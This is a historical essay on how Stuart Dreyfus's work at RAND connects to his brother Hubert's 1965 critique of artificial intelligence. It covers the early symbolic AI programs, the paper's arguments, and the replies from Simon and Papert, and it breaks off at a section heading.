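# Stuart Dreyfus and the RAND Origins of Hubert Dreyfus's Critique of Artificial Intelligence

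## Stuart Dreyfus at RAND and the hiring of his brother, to summer 1964

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, for almost half a century and became the best-known early critic of artificial intelligence (AI). His younger brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, is professor emeritus of industrial engineering and operations research there. In December 1965 the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation in Santa Monica founded to serve the US Air Force, issued Hubert's paper "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". In *Hubert Dreyfus*, Brey (2001) calls it the first detailed critique of AI.

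Hubert was an unlikely person for RAND to ask. He had gone to Harvard in 1947 and, according to the University of California's *In Memoriam Hubert Dreyfus*, found a passion there for the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that practical engagement with the world comes before any theory of it. In the early 1960s he was a junior member of the philosophy faculty at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Stuart was a programmer and mathematician in RAND's computer department, and he is the only known link between Hubert and the people who hired him.

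It is hard to establish how much he did with that position. The department had no historian or archivist, and its former head Ware (2008) writes in *RAND and the Information Evolution* that for many of its activities "There are only memories." A handful of staff charts and the front matter of the paper survive from the time. The rest of the evidence comes from recollections and from later writers who relied on them.

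### Newell, Shaw and Simon at RAND

RAND started in 1946 as an Air Force project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and later became an independent corporation. It gave its mathematicians unusual freedom. Allen Newell left graduate school at Princeton after a year to work there. In Norberg (1991), *An Interview with Allen Newell*, he recalled that the head of the mathematics division told him on his first day that he had bought all of Newell's time for the year and was now giving it back. By Newell's estimate, about a hundred consultants also visited RAND every summer. Herbert Simon, a theorist of organisations, came as a summer consultant, and Hubert Dreyfus did the same a decade later.

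Newell came to artificial intelligence through air defence. In the early 1950s he and several psychologists built a mock air-defence centre in which crews of twenty to thirty people tracked simulated aircraft for eight hours a day. Newell went to the computer centre for help producing the false radar pictures, and there he met Cliff Shaw, a taciturn programmer. The job involved almost no arithmetic. Newell later said that he had never done any numerical computing in his life; from the start he used computers to arrange and transform descriptions of things. In November 1954 Oliver Selfridge came to RAND and described a small program that recognised patterns. Newell recalled the afternoon as something close to a religious conversion. After the talk he went to Shaw's office and repeated the whole lecture to him.

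The later quarrel was over the idea he took away. By 1955, the brothers wrote together after both had moved to Berkeley, Newell and Simon had concluded that the strings of bits inside a computer could stand for anything, features of the real world as well as numbers. If thinking consists of manipulating such symbols according to rules, a computer with the right rules can think. Research on that premise is now called symbolic AI.

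The first result was the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in the elementary logic of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Its methods are simple enough to follow by hand. Take the axiom that "p or p" implies p:

(p ∨ p) ⊃ p

The program may substitute any expression for a variable, so it can put "not p" in place of p throughout and get (~p ∨ ~p) ⊃ ~p. In *Principia* "p implies q" is by definition the same as "not p, or q", and so the left-hand side can be rewritten, which gives

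(p ⊃ ~p) ⊃ ~p

One theorem in the book is that a statement that implies its own denial is false. When substitution alone fails, the program works on a smaller problem. For example, to prove "p implies r" when it already has "p implies q", it tries to prove "q implies r". Each smaller problem can lead to others, and working through every possibility soon becomes impractical, so Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program heuristics, rules of thumb that restrict what it tries.

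Before the program ran on a computer, Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students played the parts of its routines, according to *Executable Archaeology*, in which Moews and Shrager (2026) reconstructed two versions of the program and ran them. In January 1956, when there was still no machine version, Simon told a class that "Over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine". Edward Feigenbaum, one of the students, remembered that everyone looked blank. The program produced its first machine proof that August on the JOHNNIAC, a computer that RAND had built for itself, and eventually proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. For a later theorem in the same chapter, it found a shorter proof than the published one.

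Newell and Simon wanted their programs to help explain human thinking as well as prove theorems. They studied how people solved similar problems, and from those studies they took means-ends analysis, which compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for a step that reduces it. This method became the core of the General Problem Solver, which by the end of the 1950s could handle puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. They then compared the program's steps with a protocol, the record of what a person had said while solving a problem aloud, and treated a partial match as evidence about human thought. This branch of the field is called cognitive simulation. A philosopher of mind could hardly ignore it, since it amounted to a theory of the mind. Simon also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten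 years.

By the time Hubert arrived, neither Newell nor Simon was based in Santa Monica. Newell had moved in 1955 to the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, where Simon was a professor. He remained a RAND employee for some years and returned in the summers to work with Shaw, who had stayed. The department's charts for 1962, 1964 and 1966 list both Newell and Simon as outside consultants. Brey's statement that RAND engaged Hubert to evaluate "their new AI program", headed by Newell and Simon, needs correcting, because the work was about ten years old and its leaders, though highly regarded at RAND, where it had begun, were visitors.

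### Stuart's work

Stuart programmed the JOHNNIAC too, for quite different purposes. He worked with Richard Bellman, the RAND mathematician who invented dynamic programming, and in 1962 they published *Applied Dynamic Programming*. The method deals with problems in which one decision follows another, such as setting a rocket's thrust from moment to moment so that it arrives with as much fuel as possible. Bellman's method starts with the last decision and works out the best choice for every situation the rocket might then be in. It then steps back one stage and does the same, using the answers already found. This becomes difficult when it takes several quantities to describe the rocket's state, because the table of possible situations grows enormously.

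A method that takes less computation starts with a guessed sequence of decisions, runs the process forward to find the cost, and then adjusts every decision slightly in the direction that lowers it. This requires the gradient, which gives the rate at which the final cost changes as each decision changes. In a 1962 article, "The Numerical Solution of Variational Problems", Stuart showed how to compute the gradient using only the chain rule of elementary calculus, by which rates of change multiply along a sequence of dependent quantities.

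Suppose that each state x and decision u determine the next state, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), and that the cost C depends on the final state. Write λ(k) for the rate at which C changes with x(k). Then

λ(k) = λ(k+1) · ∂f/∂x(k)

∂C/∂u(k) = λ(k+1) · ∂f/∂u(k)

One finds λ for the last state directly from the cost and then works backwards. A two-stage example shows this. Let x1 = u0·x0 and x2 = u1·x1. The aim is to bring x2 to 5, so the cost is ½(x2 − 5)². Start with x0 = 1 and guess u0 = 2 and u1 = 3. Running forward gives x1 = 2 and x2 = 6, which overshoots by 1, for a cost of ½.

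The calculation then runs backward from the cost, which changes with x2 at the rate x2 − 5, or 1. Since x2 is u1 times x1, a small change in u1 moves x2 by x1 times as much, so the gradient for u1 is 1 × 2 = 2. Similarly, a small change in x1 moves x2 by u1 times as much, so the cost changes with x1 at the rate 1 × 3 = 3. This rate is the only result from the second stage used to find the gradient for u0. Because x1 is u0 times x0, that gradient is 3 × 1 = 3. Both gradients are positive, so both decisions should come down. Lowering each by a tenth of its gradient gives u0 = 1.7 and u1 = 2.8, which puts x2 at 4.76 and cuts the cost from 0.5 to about 0.03.

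Changing each decision slightly and rerunning the process is practical for two decisions, but a thousand decisions would take a thousand reruns. A single backward sweep gives every gradient at once.

The example can also be read as a very small neural network taking one step of training by backpropagation, the method that became standard in the 1980s. In this reading, x is the activity of a unit, u is the strength of a connection and 5 is the desired output. Real networks have many units side by side, pass each sum through a curved function and combine the gradients from many examples, but the backward sweep is the same. People drew this connection later. Stuart's article was about optimal control and included no network and nothing that learned. Henry J. Kelley and Arthur E. Bryson had already found these gradients, also in control theory, and Stuart added a much shorter derivation. He credited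 them in the title of a 1990 article on backpropagation, which includes the phrase "the Kelley-Bryson Gradient Procedure".

His colleagues encouraged him to take a doctorate, and in 1964 he completed one in applied mathematics at Harvard, on the calculus of variations. Stuart could have told his brother what it takes to turn a problem into instructions for a machine, which he knew from daily practice, and he worked in the same department as Shaw. As far as the charts and his publications show, he was not a member of the artificial intelligence group. The chart of May 1962 lists him in a team of programmers serving the mathematicians, and Shaw among the department's research staff.

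### How Hubert came to RAND

Hubert's interest had started with his students. *The Black Knight of A.I* (1985), a Science 85 profile written with his cooperation, gives the story as he liked to tell it. Some of his MIT students were also studying with Marvin Minsky, who founded the artificial intelligence laboratory there. They told Hubert that his philosophy of mind was out of date because Minsky's people were about to solve the problems of understanding and perception. Hubert felt that this could not be true, because it would mean Heidegger was wrong. When Simon gave a talk on the subject in the spring of 1961, Hubert replied in print with a half-page objection, his first publication on computers.

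According to Brey, the students' challenge led Hubert to start talking with Stuart about computers and how they work, and RAND recruited Hubert as a philosophical consultant "via this contact." This could mean that Stuart recommended his brother to the head of department, or only that people at RAND had heard of Hubert because they knew Stuart.

Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed many of those involved for *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, instead gives the central role to Paul Armer, who ran the computer department for most of its early life. Armer told her that he thought he was hiring an impartial critic and had not known about the printed objection to Simon. The two accounts are compatible, since McCorduck's concerns who made the decision and Brey's concerns how the name came up, and Armer was Stuart's head of department. Armer was also willing to trust his own judgement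 in hiring. By one account in Ware's book, he hired Shaw even though Shaw's academic record had not impressed him.

If Stuart did suggest hiring his brother, he seems not to have mentioned that Hubert had already taken sides against Simon. That may be slight evidence that he made no formal recommendation, but a brother might leave this out, or Armer might have forgotten it by the time McCorduck asked.

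The department's staff charts, which Ware reprints, show that Hubert's arrangement with RAND began before the summer of 1965. Some accounts mistakenly say Armer hired him for that summer, in the same year as the paper.

| Chart | Stuart Dreyfus | Hubert Dreyfus | Paul Armer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1962 | programmer, on leave | not among the consultants | head of department |
| March 1964 | staff, special assignments | consultant | associate head |
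| May 1966 | special assignments, on leave | not among the consultants | associate head |

The list of consultants for March 1964 includes an "H. Dreyfus", along with Minsky, Newell and Simon. RAND must therefore have hired him in the preceding twenty-two months. Ware replaced Armer as head during the same period, so Armer may have been either head or deputy when he made the decision. According to a note on its first page, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Hubert Dreyfus, 1965) originated in an informal talk Dreyfus gave at RAND in August 1964, which fits this chronology.

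The mistaken year probably comes from the paper's publication date, and perhaps also from its text, parts of which Hubert must have written or revised in 1965. He remarks, for instance, that the world chess championship Simon had promised for 1967 is "only two years away". He may well have gone back to Santa Monica in the summer of 1965 to finish the paper. But Brey's account, which has him writing it in 1964, fits the documents better than those that begin in 1965.

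None of these sources shows that Stuart proposed his brother to RAND, and Hubert does not thank him for it in either of two places where he could easily have done so. The acknowledgments to the 1965 paper thank Stuart and three other people for "their interest, encouragement, and helpful suggestions". One of the three is Robert Reinstedt, who had been Armer's special assistant. *What Computers Can't Do* (Hubert Dreyfus, 1972), the book that grew out of the paper, names Stuart among the critical readers and, separately, RAND among the bodies that supported the research. So Stuart discussed computers with his brother beforehand and commented on the drafts. The claim that he was the contact rests on Brey and is very likely true given where he worked, but it is a guess that he instigated the hiring.

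It is also uncertain whether Stuart was in the building when Hubert gave his talk. He was on the staff in March 1964, five months earlier, and the 1964 chart, unlike those of 1962 and 1966, does not mark him as on leave. But it does not mark anyone as on leave; its only asterisk denotes people with two assignments. It also has no definition of "special assignment", and Stuart finished his doctorate on the other side of the country that year. He was most likely still a RAND employee in August 1964, but no document places him in Santa Monica that month.

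## What "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" argued, 1964–1965

"Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" grew out of Hubert's August 1964 talk and is ninety pages long. RAND issued it in a series it describes as less formal than its reports and exempt from rigorous peer review, and included a note on the first page that the views were the author's own.

Hubert Dreyfus began by complaining that other philosophers had not looked at what existing machines could do. Some asked whether a robot that behaved exactly like a person would really be thinking, and others insisted that no machine could love or make a moral choice. He proposed asking a more modest question, which was how far anyone could program a digital computer to do what children and some animals do, such as play a game, solve a simple problem, read a sentence or recognise a pattern.

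### Ten-year predictions and eight years of results

Hubert measured the field against a speech that Simon gave at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published it as joint work. Simon predicted that within ten years:

- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out;
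- a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem;
- critics would find considerable aesthetic value in music that a computer had written;
- most psychological theories would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about such programs.

He added that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn and that create". Hubert quoted all of this but left out a warning from earlier in the speech that successful programs of this kind were "still very few" (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). Simon never withdrew the predictions. In an e-mail exchange with Rapaport, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again in the same position (Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

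Hubert checked the predictions about chess and theorems two years before they were due. He did not assess the prediction about music, and he dropped it from the list when he reused the passage in his 1972 book. In game playing, problem solving and machine translation, he found "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". Pattern recognition, the fourth field he looked at, had been difficult from the start.

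Claims about chess programs went well beyond what the programs could do. In 1956 a Los Alamos group's program played weak but legal chess on a reduced board, and a year later another program played on the full board. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described a more elaborate program, which they admitted was not fully debugged. In October 1960 it lost its last official game in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Hubert gives no source for that game, although he documents most of his other examples. Meanwhile, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game.

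Theorem-proving had a similar history. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed. Hubert traced the proof to Pappus, around AD 300, and the theorem was only that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems, but this looked less impressive once the logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. This mattered to Hubert because Simon held that heuristics were at the core of human problem solving. But Wang's program also ran on a digital computer, so the comparison counts more against Newell and Simon's theory of thought than against the prospects of artificial intelligence.

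The most expensive disappointment was machine translation. Programmers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on research. Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first such dictionary, now thought the outlook "grim" for anyone still hoping for high-quality translation without human help. In pattern recognition, programs could read hand-printed letters, but programmers usually had to tell them which features to look for.

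Hubert recognised that the slowdown had more than one possible explanation. Research might be getting steadily harder while still moving towards its goal, or it might be using methods that could never reach it, like a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon and reports progress all the way to the top. To decide between these, he needed to explain why the programs had stalled.

### What the programs left out

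Hubert Dreyfus argued that people avoid the difficulties that had stalled the programs because they process information in ways the programs did not. He described three such ways.

The first is fringe consciousness, and Dreyfus's main example is chess. In checkers, forced captures and blocked pieces limit the possible continuations enough for a program to look up to twenty moves ahead. In chess the possibilities multiply too fast, so a program needs heuristics, and every heuristic tried so far had either discarded some good moves or left too many to search. Simon believed that chess masters had better heuristics and that their protocols would reveal them.

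Hubert examined the start of one of Simon's own protocols, in which a chess player first remarks, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", meaning a rook. The player then works through a pawn advance, a bishop's retreat and a queen check that would win the rook. Hubert called the second step "counting out" and agreed that a computer could do it. He called the first "zeroing in". The player does not report examining the other pieces one by one. In Hubert's view, something about the whole board drew the player's attention to the rook's corner, much as people notice a clock's ticking only when it stops, or see the front of a familiar house as having depth because they are dimly aware of the rooms behind it.

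Simon could reply that the player had searched unconsciously. Hubert asked why, if the unconscious search is fast and accurate, the player does not let it run until the best move comes to mind. He also asked what the player gains by switching to a slow, conscious version of the search if the unconscious one is poor.

This works less well for the rook than Hubert supposed. A program can find an undefended piece without looking ahead, by checking whether anything protects each of the opponent's pieces, sixteen at most. Hubert dismissed the idea that the player had done this as "Impossible!" and cited an estimate that people consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move, but checking the pieces in one position adds no new positions. Remarks such as "he looks weak over here" supported Hubert's case better, since weakness can depend on the whole arrangement and nobody had a list of what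 to check. The player did not report how he noticed the rook, so unconscious search and fringe consciousness are both guesses about what happened before he spoke.

The second human ability is telling the essential from the accidental. Here Hubert used the General Problem Solver, which turned one logical expression into another by applying a fixed set of rules. One of them, rule 8, allows a person who has "A and B" to conclude A, or to conclude B. At one point in a protocol that Newell and Simon had published, the expression was

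(~R ∨ ~P) · (R ∨ Q)

where the dot means "and". The human subject dealt with both possible conclusions, the left half and the right half, together. The program took up one, and then went through a separate cycle for the other. Newell and Simon suggested that the subject might have followed the program's steps covertly and reported the two results at once.

Hubert thought it more likely that the subject had seen that the two halves played the same role in the problem at that stage. A programmer could add a routine for deciding when to treat two halves alike, but that would widen the gap between the program and the subject's report, because the routine would add more steps the subject had not reported.

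Newell and Simon listed five such exceptions. Hubert considered the most serious to be the one in which the subject went back and corrected an earlier step, and Newell and Simon conceded that nothing in the program corresponded to this. He compared them to a Galileo whose law of falling bodies held for all but five objects. The comparison is a little unfair, since they had elsewhere called the program a first approximation, and Hubert allowed that a working hypothesis can survive exceptions. But they had also concluded that a finite set of laws could explain the free behaviour of a reasonably intelligent person, and one subject's protocol with five unexplained exceptions is not enough to support that.

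Hubert found stronger evidence in Newell, Shaw and Simon's work on planning. To let a program plan, they had divided twelve logical operations into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones. Reducing "P or P" to "P" was essential, while changing "P or Q" to "Q or P" was not. The program then solved a simplified problem using only the essential operations and used the result as its plan. But the researchers had drawn the distinction themselves before they wrote the program, and Hubert thought that drawing it was the part of the task that required insight.

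Hubert's example of the third ability, tolerance of ambiguity, comes from translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, asked how a computer could understand "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a computer every fact of this kind. Hubert added that even if the number of facts were manageable, a program would also need strict rules for using them, and people do not speak by strict rules. "Stand near me" can mean pressed up against the speaker, if the listener is a child in a crowd, or a mile away, if he is a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. The listener makes the phrase only as precise as the situation requires.

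Hubert argued that recognising complicated patterns takes all three abilities at once. Someone who identifies an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne compares it with a typical Cézanne, and may be unable to name one feature that all Cézannes share.

Hubert thought researchers were confident because they took it for granted that all thinking breaks down into simple, definite steps, which he called the associationist assumption. They could also defend it with an argument from physics. The brain is a physical object, equations describe physical processes, and a digital computer can solve equations, so a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. Hubert accepted this argument but denied that it supported the assumption. Equations describe a chemical solution settling into equilibrium, but the solution does not calculate anything. Likewise, a computer that solved the brain's equations would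 be processing facts about chemistry, which would not show that the person had been thinking in discrete steps. Besides, nobody knew the equations, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long.

He therefore conceded that a digital computer could in principle reproduce intelligent behaviour by simulating a brain. This is hard to reconcile with the last part of the paper, where he claims to find a limit that holds in principle. His arguments there can apply only to programs that work with explicit, separate facts, which is how everyone he discussed was trying to reproduce intelligence.

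### The four areas and the need for another kind of computer

"Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" used betting on a horse race to illustrate the problem of deciding what information a program would need. A bettor usually looks at the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. Hubert thought that people cope because these possibilities stay at the fringe of consciousness. He did not explain how people notice the right one when it matters, and bettors miss such facts too.

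Planning raises a similar difficulty. A program that sorted essential operations from inessential ones would need another program to structure its own task, and so on without end, unless a person stepped in. In chess, whether a piece is in danger depends on factors such as which side has the initiative, but a full definition of those factors would refer back to which pieces are in danger. A human player avoids this circularity by defining danger only as precisely as the next move requires.

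Hubert then sorted intelligent activity into four areas.

| Area | Examples | Kind of program | His verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Associationistic | learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | list search or decision tree | programmable |
| Non-formal | riddles, ordinary language, everyday problems | none | out of reach |
| Simple formal | tic-tac-toe, checkers, logic with a mechanical procedure | algorithm or limited search | programmable |
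| Complex formal | chess, go, mathematics without a mechanical procedure | heuristics that cut down the search | possible to a small extent |

This scheme accounts well for the record up to 1965. Wang succeeded because elementary logic is a simple formal system that needs no insight, and the translators failed because they had applied a method suited to dictionaries to ordinary language. The scheme's weakest distinction is between checkers and chess. Both games have exact rules and a finite number of positions, and Hubert granted that simple and complex systems differed in degree, though exponential growth made this a difference in kind in practice. If so, a faster machine or a better search method could move the boundary. Seymour Papert of MIT later wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that he found "nothing but muddle" in this part of the argument.

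Hubert believed that no improvement in programming would be enough for non-formal activity, or for the parts of chess and mathematics that depend on insight. A digital computer handles separate, unambiguous items, and these activities depend on information that a programmer cannot put in that form. He found support in Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had suggested that efficient machines for translation and pattern recognition might need a different design, in which no single component would carry out a simple, easily described function and the machine would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". The only existing prototype Hubert could name was the human brain. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) connects these remarks with the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt proposed in 1957, though Hubert's bibliography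 includes nothing by Rosenblatt.

In the meantime he recommended that people and computers work together. A chess player who zeroed in on a promising area and then had a machine count out the moves would be "a formidable opponent".

The title comes from an analogy in the closing pages. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this early success kept them trying for centuries to turn lead into gold. They failed because no chemical process can do it. Physicists later made gold from lead by working on the atomic nucleus. Hubert thought that artificial intelligence researchers were also working at the wrong level, and that a few early successes had stopped them from noticing.

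The comparison to alchemy was insulting, but it leaves open that the goal may be reachable by other means, which fits Dreyfus's hopes for a different machine. Plenty of successful sciences also had early successes followed by long difficulties, so the comparison is not evidence. Only someone who already accepts that intelligent activity is discontinuous has reason to group artificial intelligence with alchemy.

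The optimists Hubert criticised included Paul Armer, who had hired him. Armer had written that there might be a limit to what machines could do but that there was no evidence it was close. Hubert quoted this, replied that the limit was near, and added that continuing with such optimism "borders on self-delusion".

### Looking for Stuart in the text

Stuart's name appears once, in the acknowledgments, with those of Reinstedt and two philosophers, Ingrid Stadler and Samuel Todes. Hubert does not say what any of them contributed.

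The bibliography has 43 entries, none of them by Stuart or Bellman, and the text never mentions dynamic programming. Eight are RAND publications, mostly by Newell and Simon, which Hubert could have obtained as a RAND consultant without Stuart's help. He credits his main ideas to others: fringe consciousness to William James and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, insight to the psychologist Max Wertheimer, and the account of language to Bar-Hillel, Oettinger and Ludwig Wittgenstein. He could have found Polanyi's essay in a 1963 collection, *The Modeling of Mind*, which also includes Newell's paper on chess and one by Wang.

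Brey stresses that the critique is rooted in phenomenology, the tradition of Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty that starts from a description of experience. Hubert said little about these roots in 1965. The bibliography doesn't include Heidegger, and Hubert mentions Merleau-Ponty's view that intelligence requires a body only in a footnote, where he declines to defend it.

Hubert did not cite Bellman, an obvious ally at RAND. Bellman (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, had attacked the speech with which Hubert opened his case, writing from a RAND address in the journal that had published it. Bellman joked that anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet should never make negative predictions. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that he also called it irresponsible to describe machines as thinking, learning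 and creating without carefully stating what those words meant. Simon and Newell replied that the words meant exactly what they mean when applied to people.

By 1962 Stuart had written a book with Bellman. If he was supplying his brother with material against Simon, it is odd that the paper does not cite this letter. This is only an argument from silence, since Stuart may not have thought of the letter, or Hubert may have known it and preferred his own objections. But Hubert also did not cite Bellman (1964), *On the Application of Dynamic Programming to the Determination of Optimal Play*, which outlined how to compute perfect play in most king-and-pawn endings and, very probably, in all of checkers. RAND published it in the year of Hubert's talk, and it would have supported his decision to class checkers as a computable game.

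Stuart's own work suggests an objection to one of Hubert's arguments. Hubert argued that a chess program must either treat "danger" in isolation, and play crudely, or follow every connection and end up reasoning in a circle. Stuart's gradient method started from a guess and improved interdependent decisions in repeated passes. A programmer might try something similar with interdependent definitions. The paper does not consider this approach, though it might not have worked for chess.

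Only one passage comes close to Stuart's field. Hubert suggests that the brain might process information as a whole, much as a network of electrical resistors can find the shortest path through a maze of connections without trying the routes one by one. Finding a shortest path is a standard problem in dynamic programming, so Stuart could well have given him the example, but Hubert names no source, and anyone who knew about analogue computers could also have suggested it.

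The 1972 book does not clarify Stuart's influence either. Hubert Dreyfus thanks him as one of eleven readers, but the index has no entry for him, though it lists three pages for Todes, another of the eleven. The brothers' conversations about computers before RAND hired Hubert may have informed any of the technical passages, but Hubert did not record what he learned from them.

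## How Newell, Simon and other AI researchers responded, 1965–1968

### Armer's decision and the RAND name

Armer had expected a neutral assessment of artificial intelligence and was surprised to receive an attack. He held the paper back for a time before deciding to release it. McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think*, quotes him as saying that a conclusion he disliked "was no reason not to publish it." The paper is dated sixteen months after Hubert's talk, but Hubert was still writing in 1965, so Armer can have caused only part of that delay. The decision to publish does Armer credit, since Hubert ridiculed Armer's own published opinion in the paper. Hubert also ridiculed Fred Gruenberger, a colleague of Armer's at RAND, who had proposed aiming for a chess program better than any human player.

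Simon was angry that RAND had published the paper. "What I resent about this was the RAND name attached to that garbage," he told McCorduck. He also accused Hubert of playing "politics" to gain RAND's prestige for his ideas. McCorduck collected these remarks in the 1970s, when she and Simon were friends. In *Herbert Simon*, a chapter of her memoirs, she recalls that he stopped at her house for sherry almost every week, and that she would not willingly have faced his "weed-whacker rhetoric" in a debate. The anger sounds authentic, but the wording dates from about ten years after the event. The remarks also aren't evidence that Simon asked Armer to suppress the paper.

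RAND had not endorsed the paper and had tried to distance itself from it. The first-page note that disclaimed Hubert's views added that RAND reproduced such papers "as a courtesy to members of its staff." But the same page has "The RAND Corporation, Santa Monica, California" directly under Dreyfus's name, where a reader would expect MIT, and the note about staff makes a visiting consultant look like an employee. People could easily have taken the paper for a RAND study, and Simon had some reason to mind that. The charge of politics has less support. Armer chose to publish the paper against his own opinion, and RAND had put its name on plenty of Newell and Simon's work too.

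Newell's reaction is much harder to document. The insults that later writers repeat are Simon's, and the two men's collaboration is not a good reason to attribute them to Newell as well. Hubert had also treated the two men differently. He called Newell's 1955 survey of the problems of computer chess "sober", and he praised a 1962 paper in which Newell admitted, with "a candor rare in the field", that most of the problems of organising such programs remained unsolved. But he accused Simon of turning cautious results into enthusiastic claims. Newell may therefore have had less to be angry about, although Hubert did accuse him, along with the other makers of the 1958 chess program, of keeping quiet about its defeats.

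Neither Newell nor Simon is on record as objecting that Hubert's brother worked at RAND. Simon did complain about politics, but as McCorduck reports it, his complaint concerned only the use of RAND's name. The connection was no secret, since Stuart's name was in the acknowledgments. Nobody else appears to have raised it at the time, not even Seymour Papert, who wrote the longest reply and was looking hard for weaknesses.

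### The chess match

The paper soon reached people outside the field. On 11 June 1966 *The New Yorker* ran a short item on it, including the story of the ten-year-old who had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program. McCorduck thought the magazine told it with "even more than its usual smugness".

By then Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, was writing Mac Hack, a much better program that played creditable tournament chess. Like earlier programs, it used a separate routine to pick out plausible moves and then followed their consequences. Greenblatt could vary how strict the routine was at different depths. For instance, the program could consider every legal move for the first few turns ahead and become selective only beyond that, so that it did not fall into the short traps that catch novices. He also made it easy for programmers to see what the program was doing and change it.

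In 1967 Papert arranged for Hubert to play Mac Hack, and Hubert lost. The newsletter of SIGART, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery, printed the game. Its headline credited Dreyfus with the statement "A Ten Year Old Can Beat the Machine" and added "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". Beside the game, the newsletter reprinted a phrase from the 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

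Hubert protested that this misrepresented him, because he had described the programs of 1965 and made no prediction. Simon replied that people bitten by Hubert's "sharp-toothed prose" were likely to bite back. He suggested that Hubert cool things down, "a recovery of your sense of humor being a good first step." McCorduck later reprinted the reply.

Hubert was right about the sentence itself. He had written "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", and then remarked that the championship Simon had promised was two years away. The newsletter dropped the word "Still", which was the plainest sign that Hubert was reporting on the present.

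Papert thought this defence missed the point. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he asked whether Hubert would have bothered to state the fact if he had known that a strong program was about to appear. Hubert had also predicted in the 1965 paper that significant progress in areas such as chess would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer. Papert asked whether Mac Hack counted as significant progress. If it did not, because it was no world champion, then Hubert was only denying that machines would soon surpass people, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves. If it did, his way of judging the limit had already failed once.

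The defeat of one amateur is better evidence about chess than about translation or everyday problem solving, where it is weak, and Papert did not claim otherwise. Hubert had taken the early programs' poor play as a sign of some deep obstacle, but they had played very few games, and Papert was almost certain that they were full of programming errors. Mac Hack ran on an ordinary digital computer, and Papert thought it might be the first chess program with few enough errors for anyone to judge its method.

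### Papert's memo

Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky, wrote his reply in January 1968 as a memo of MIT's Project MAC. He subtitled it "A Budget of Fallacies" and marked it as a draft not for distribution. The memo also covers two later articles by Hubert, who had questioned in one of them whether a computer-controlled arm could move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert said that he had started the ping-pong story himself, as a joke, and that the same robot had already caught a thrown ball.

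He wrote that he had no quarrel with Hubert's conclusions as such, which "the taxi driver and my maiden Aunt Agatha" held just as firmly. He complained that people who liked the conclusions were praising bad arguments. He separated three claims that he thought Hubert conflated: that there is some limit in principle to what digital computers can do, that research had stagnated, and that the limit was not far beyond what programs could already do.

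Papert considered the claim about a limit in principle almost empty. Neither a computer nor a person can draw a round square, and knowing that there is a limit somewhere does not help a researcher who needs to know where it is. He also accused Hubert of a "superhuman human fallacy". Papert granted that a program betting on horses might well miss the decisive fact, but answered that any human bettor will sometimes do worse than another.

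Papert thought the claim that artificial intelligence had stagnated came from looking at the wrong things. Aviation's pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, but by the 1960s a metallurgist who could not fly might make an important contribution. Artificial intelligence was similarly turning to specialised problems, which an outsider could mistake for a halt. Hubert had contrasted the moon programme, which was well under way, with the print-reading machine that researchers had expected sooner. Papert replied that the moon programme had about ten thousand times the money, and that several dozen kinds of print reader were already on sale.

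Papert also complained that Hubert relied on the earliest programs, mostly from a 1963 anthology, and wrote as if nothing had happened in chess since the child's victory in 1960. This was largely fair but overstated, since Hubert had mentioned a more recent chess program by Burton Bloom at MIT and dismissed it as playing "a stupid game". Papert listed seven people working within ten miles of Hubert whose research Hubert had ignored. Hubert seems to have taken the criticism seriously, because his 1972 book has a chapter on research from 1962 to 1967 that quotes two of the seven, Thomas Evans and Ross Quillian. Hubert concluded that their work had run into difficulties as well.

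Hubert's claim that the limit was near depended on his claim of stagnation, and Papert thought both claims failed. Papert added that Hubert asked only whether computers could do something, never how well or how large a computer it would take. This is a reasonable description of much of the paper, but it is unfair to the opening, where Hubert asks "to what extent" a computer can show simple intelligent behaviour.

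### When one method fails

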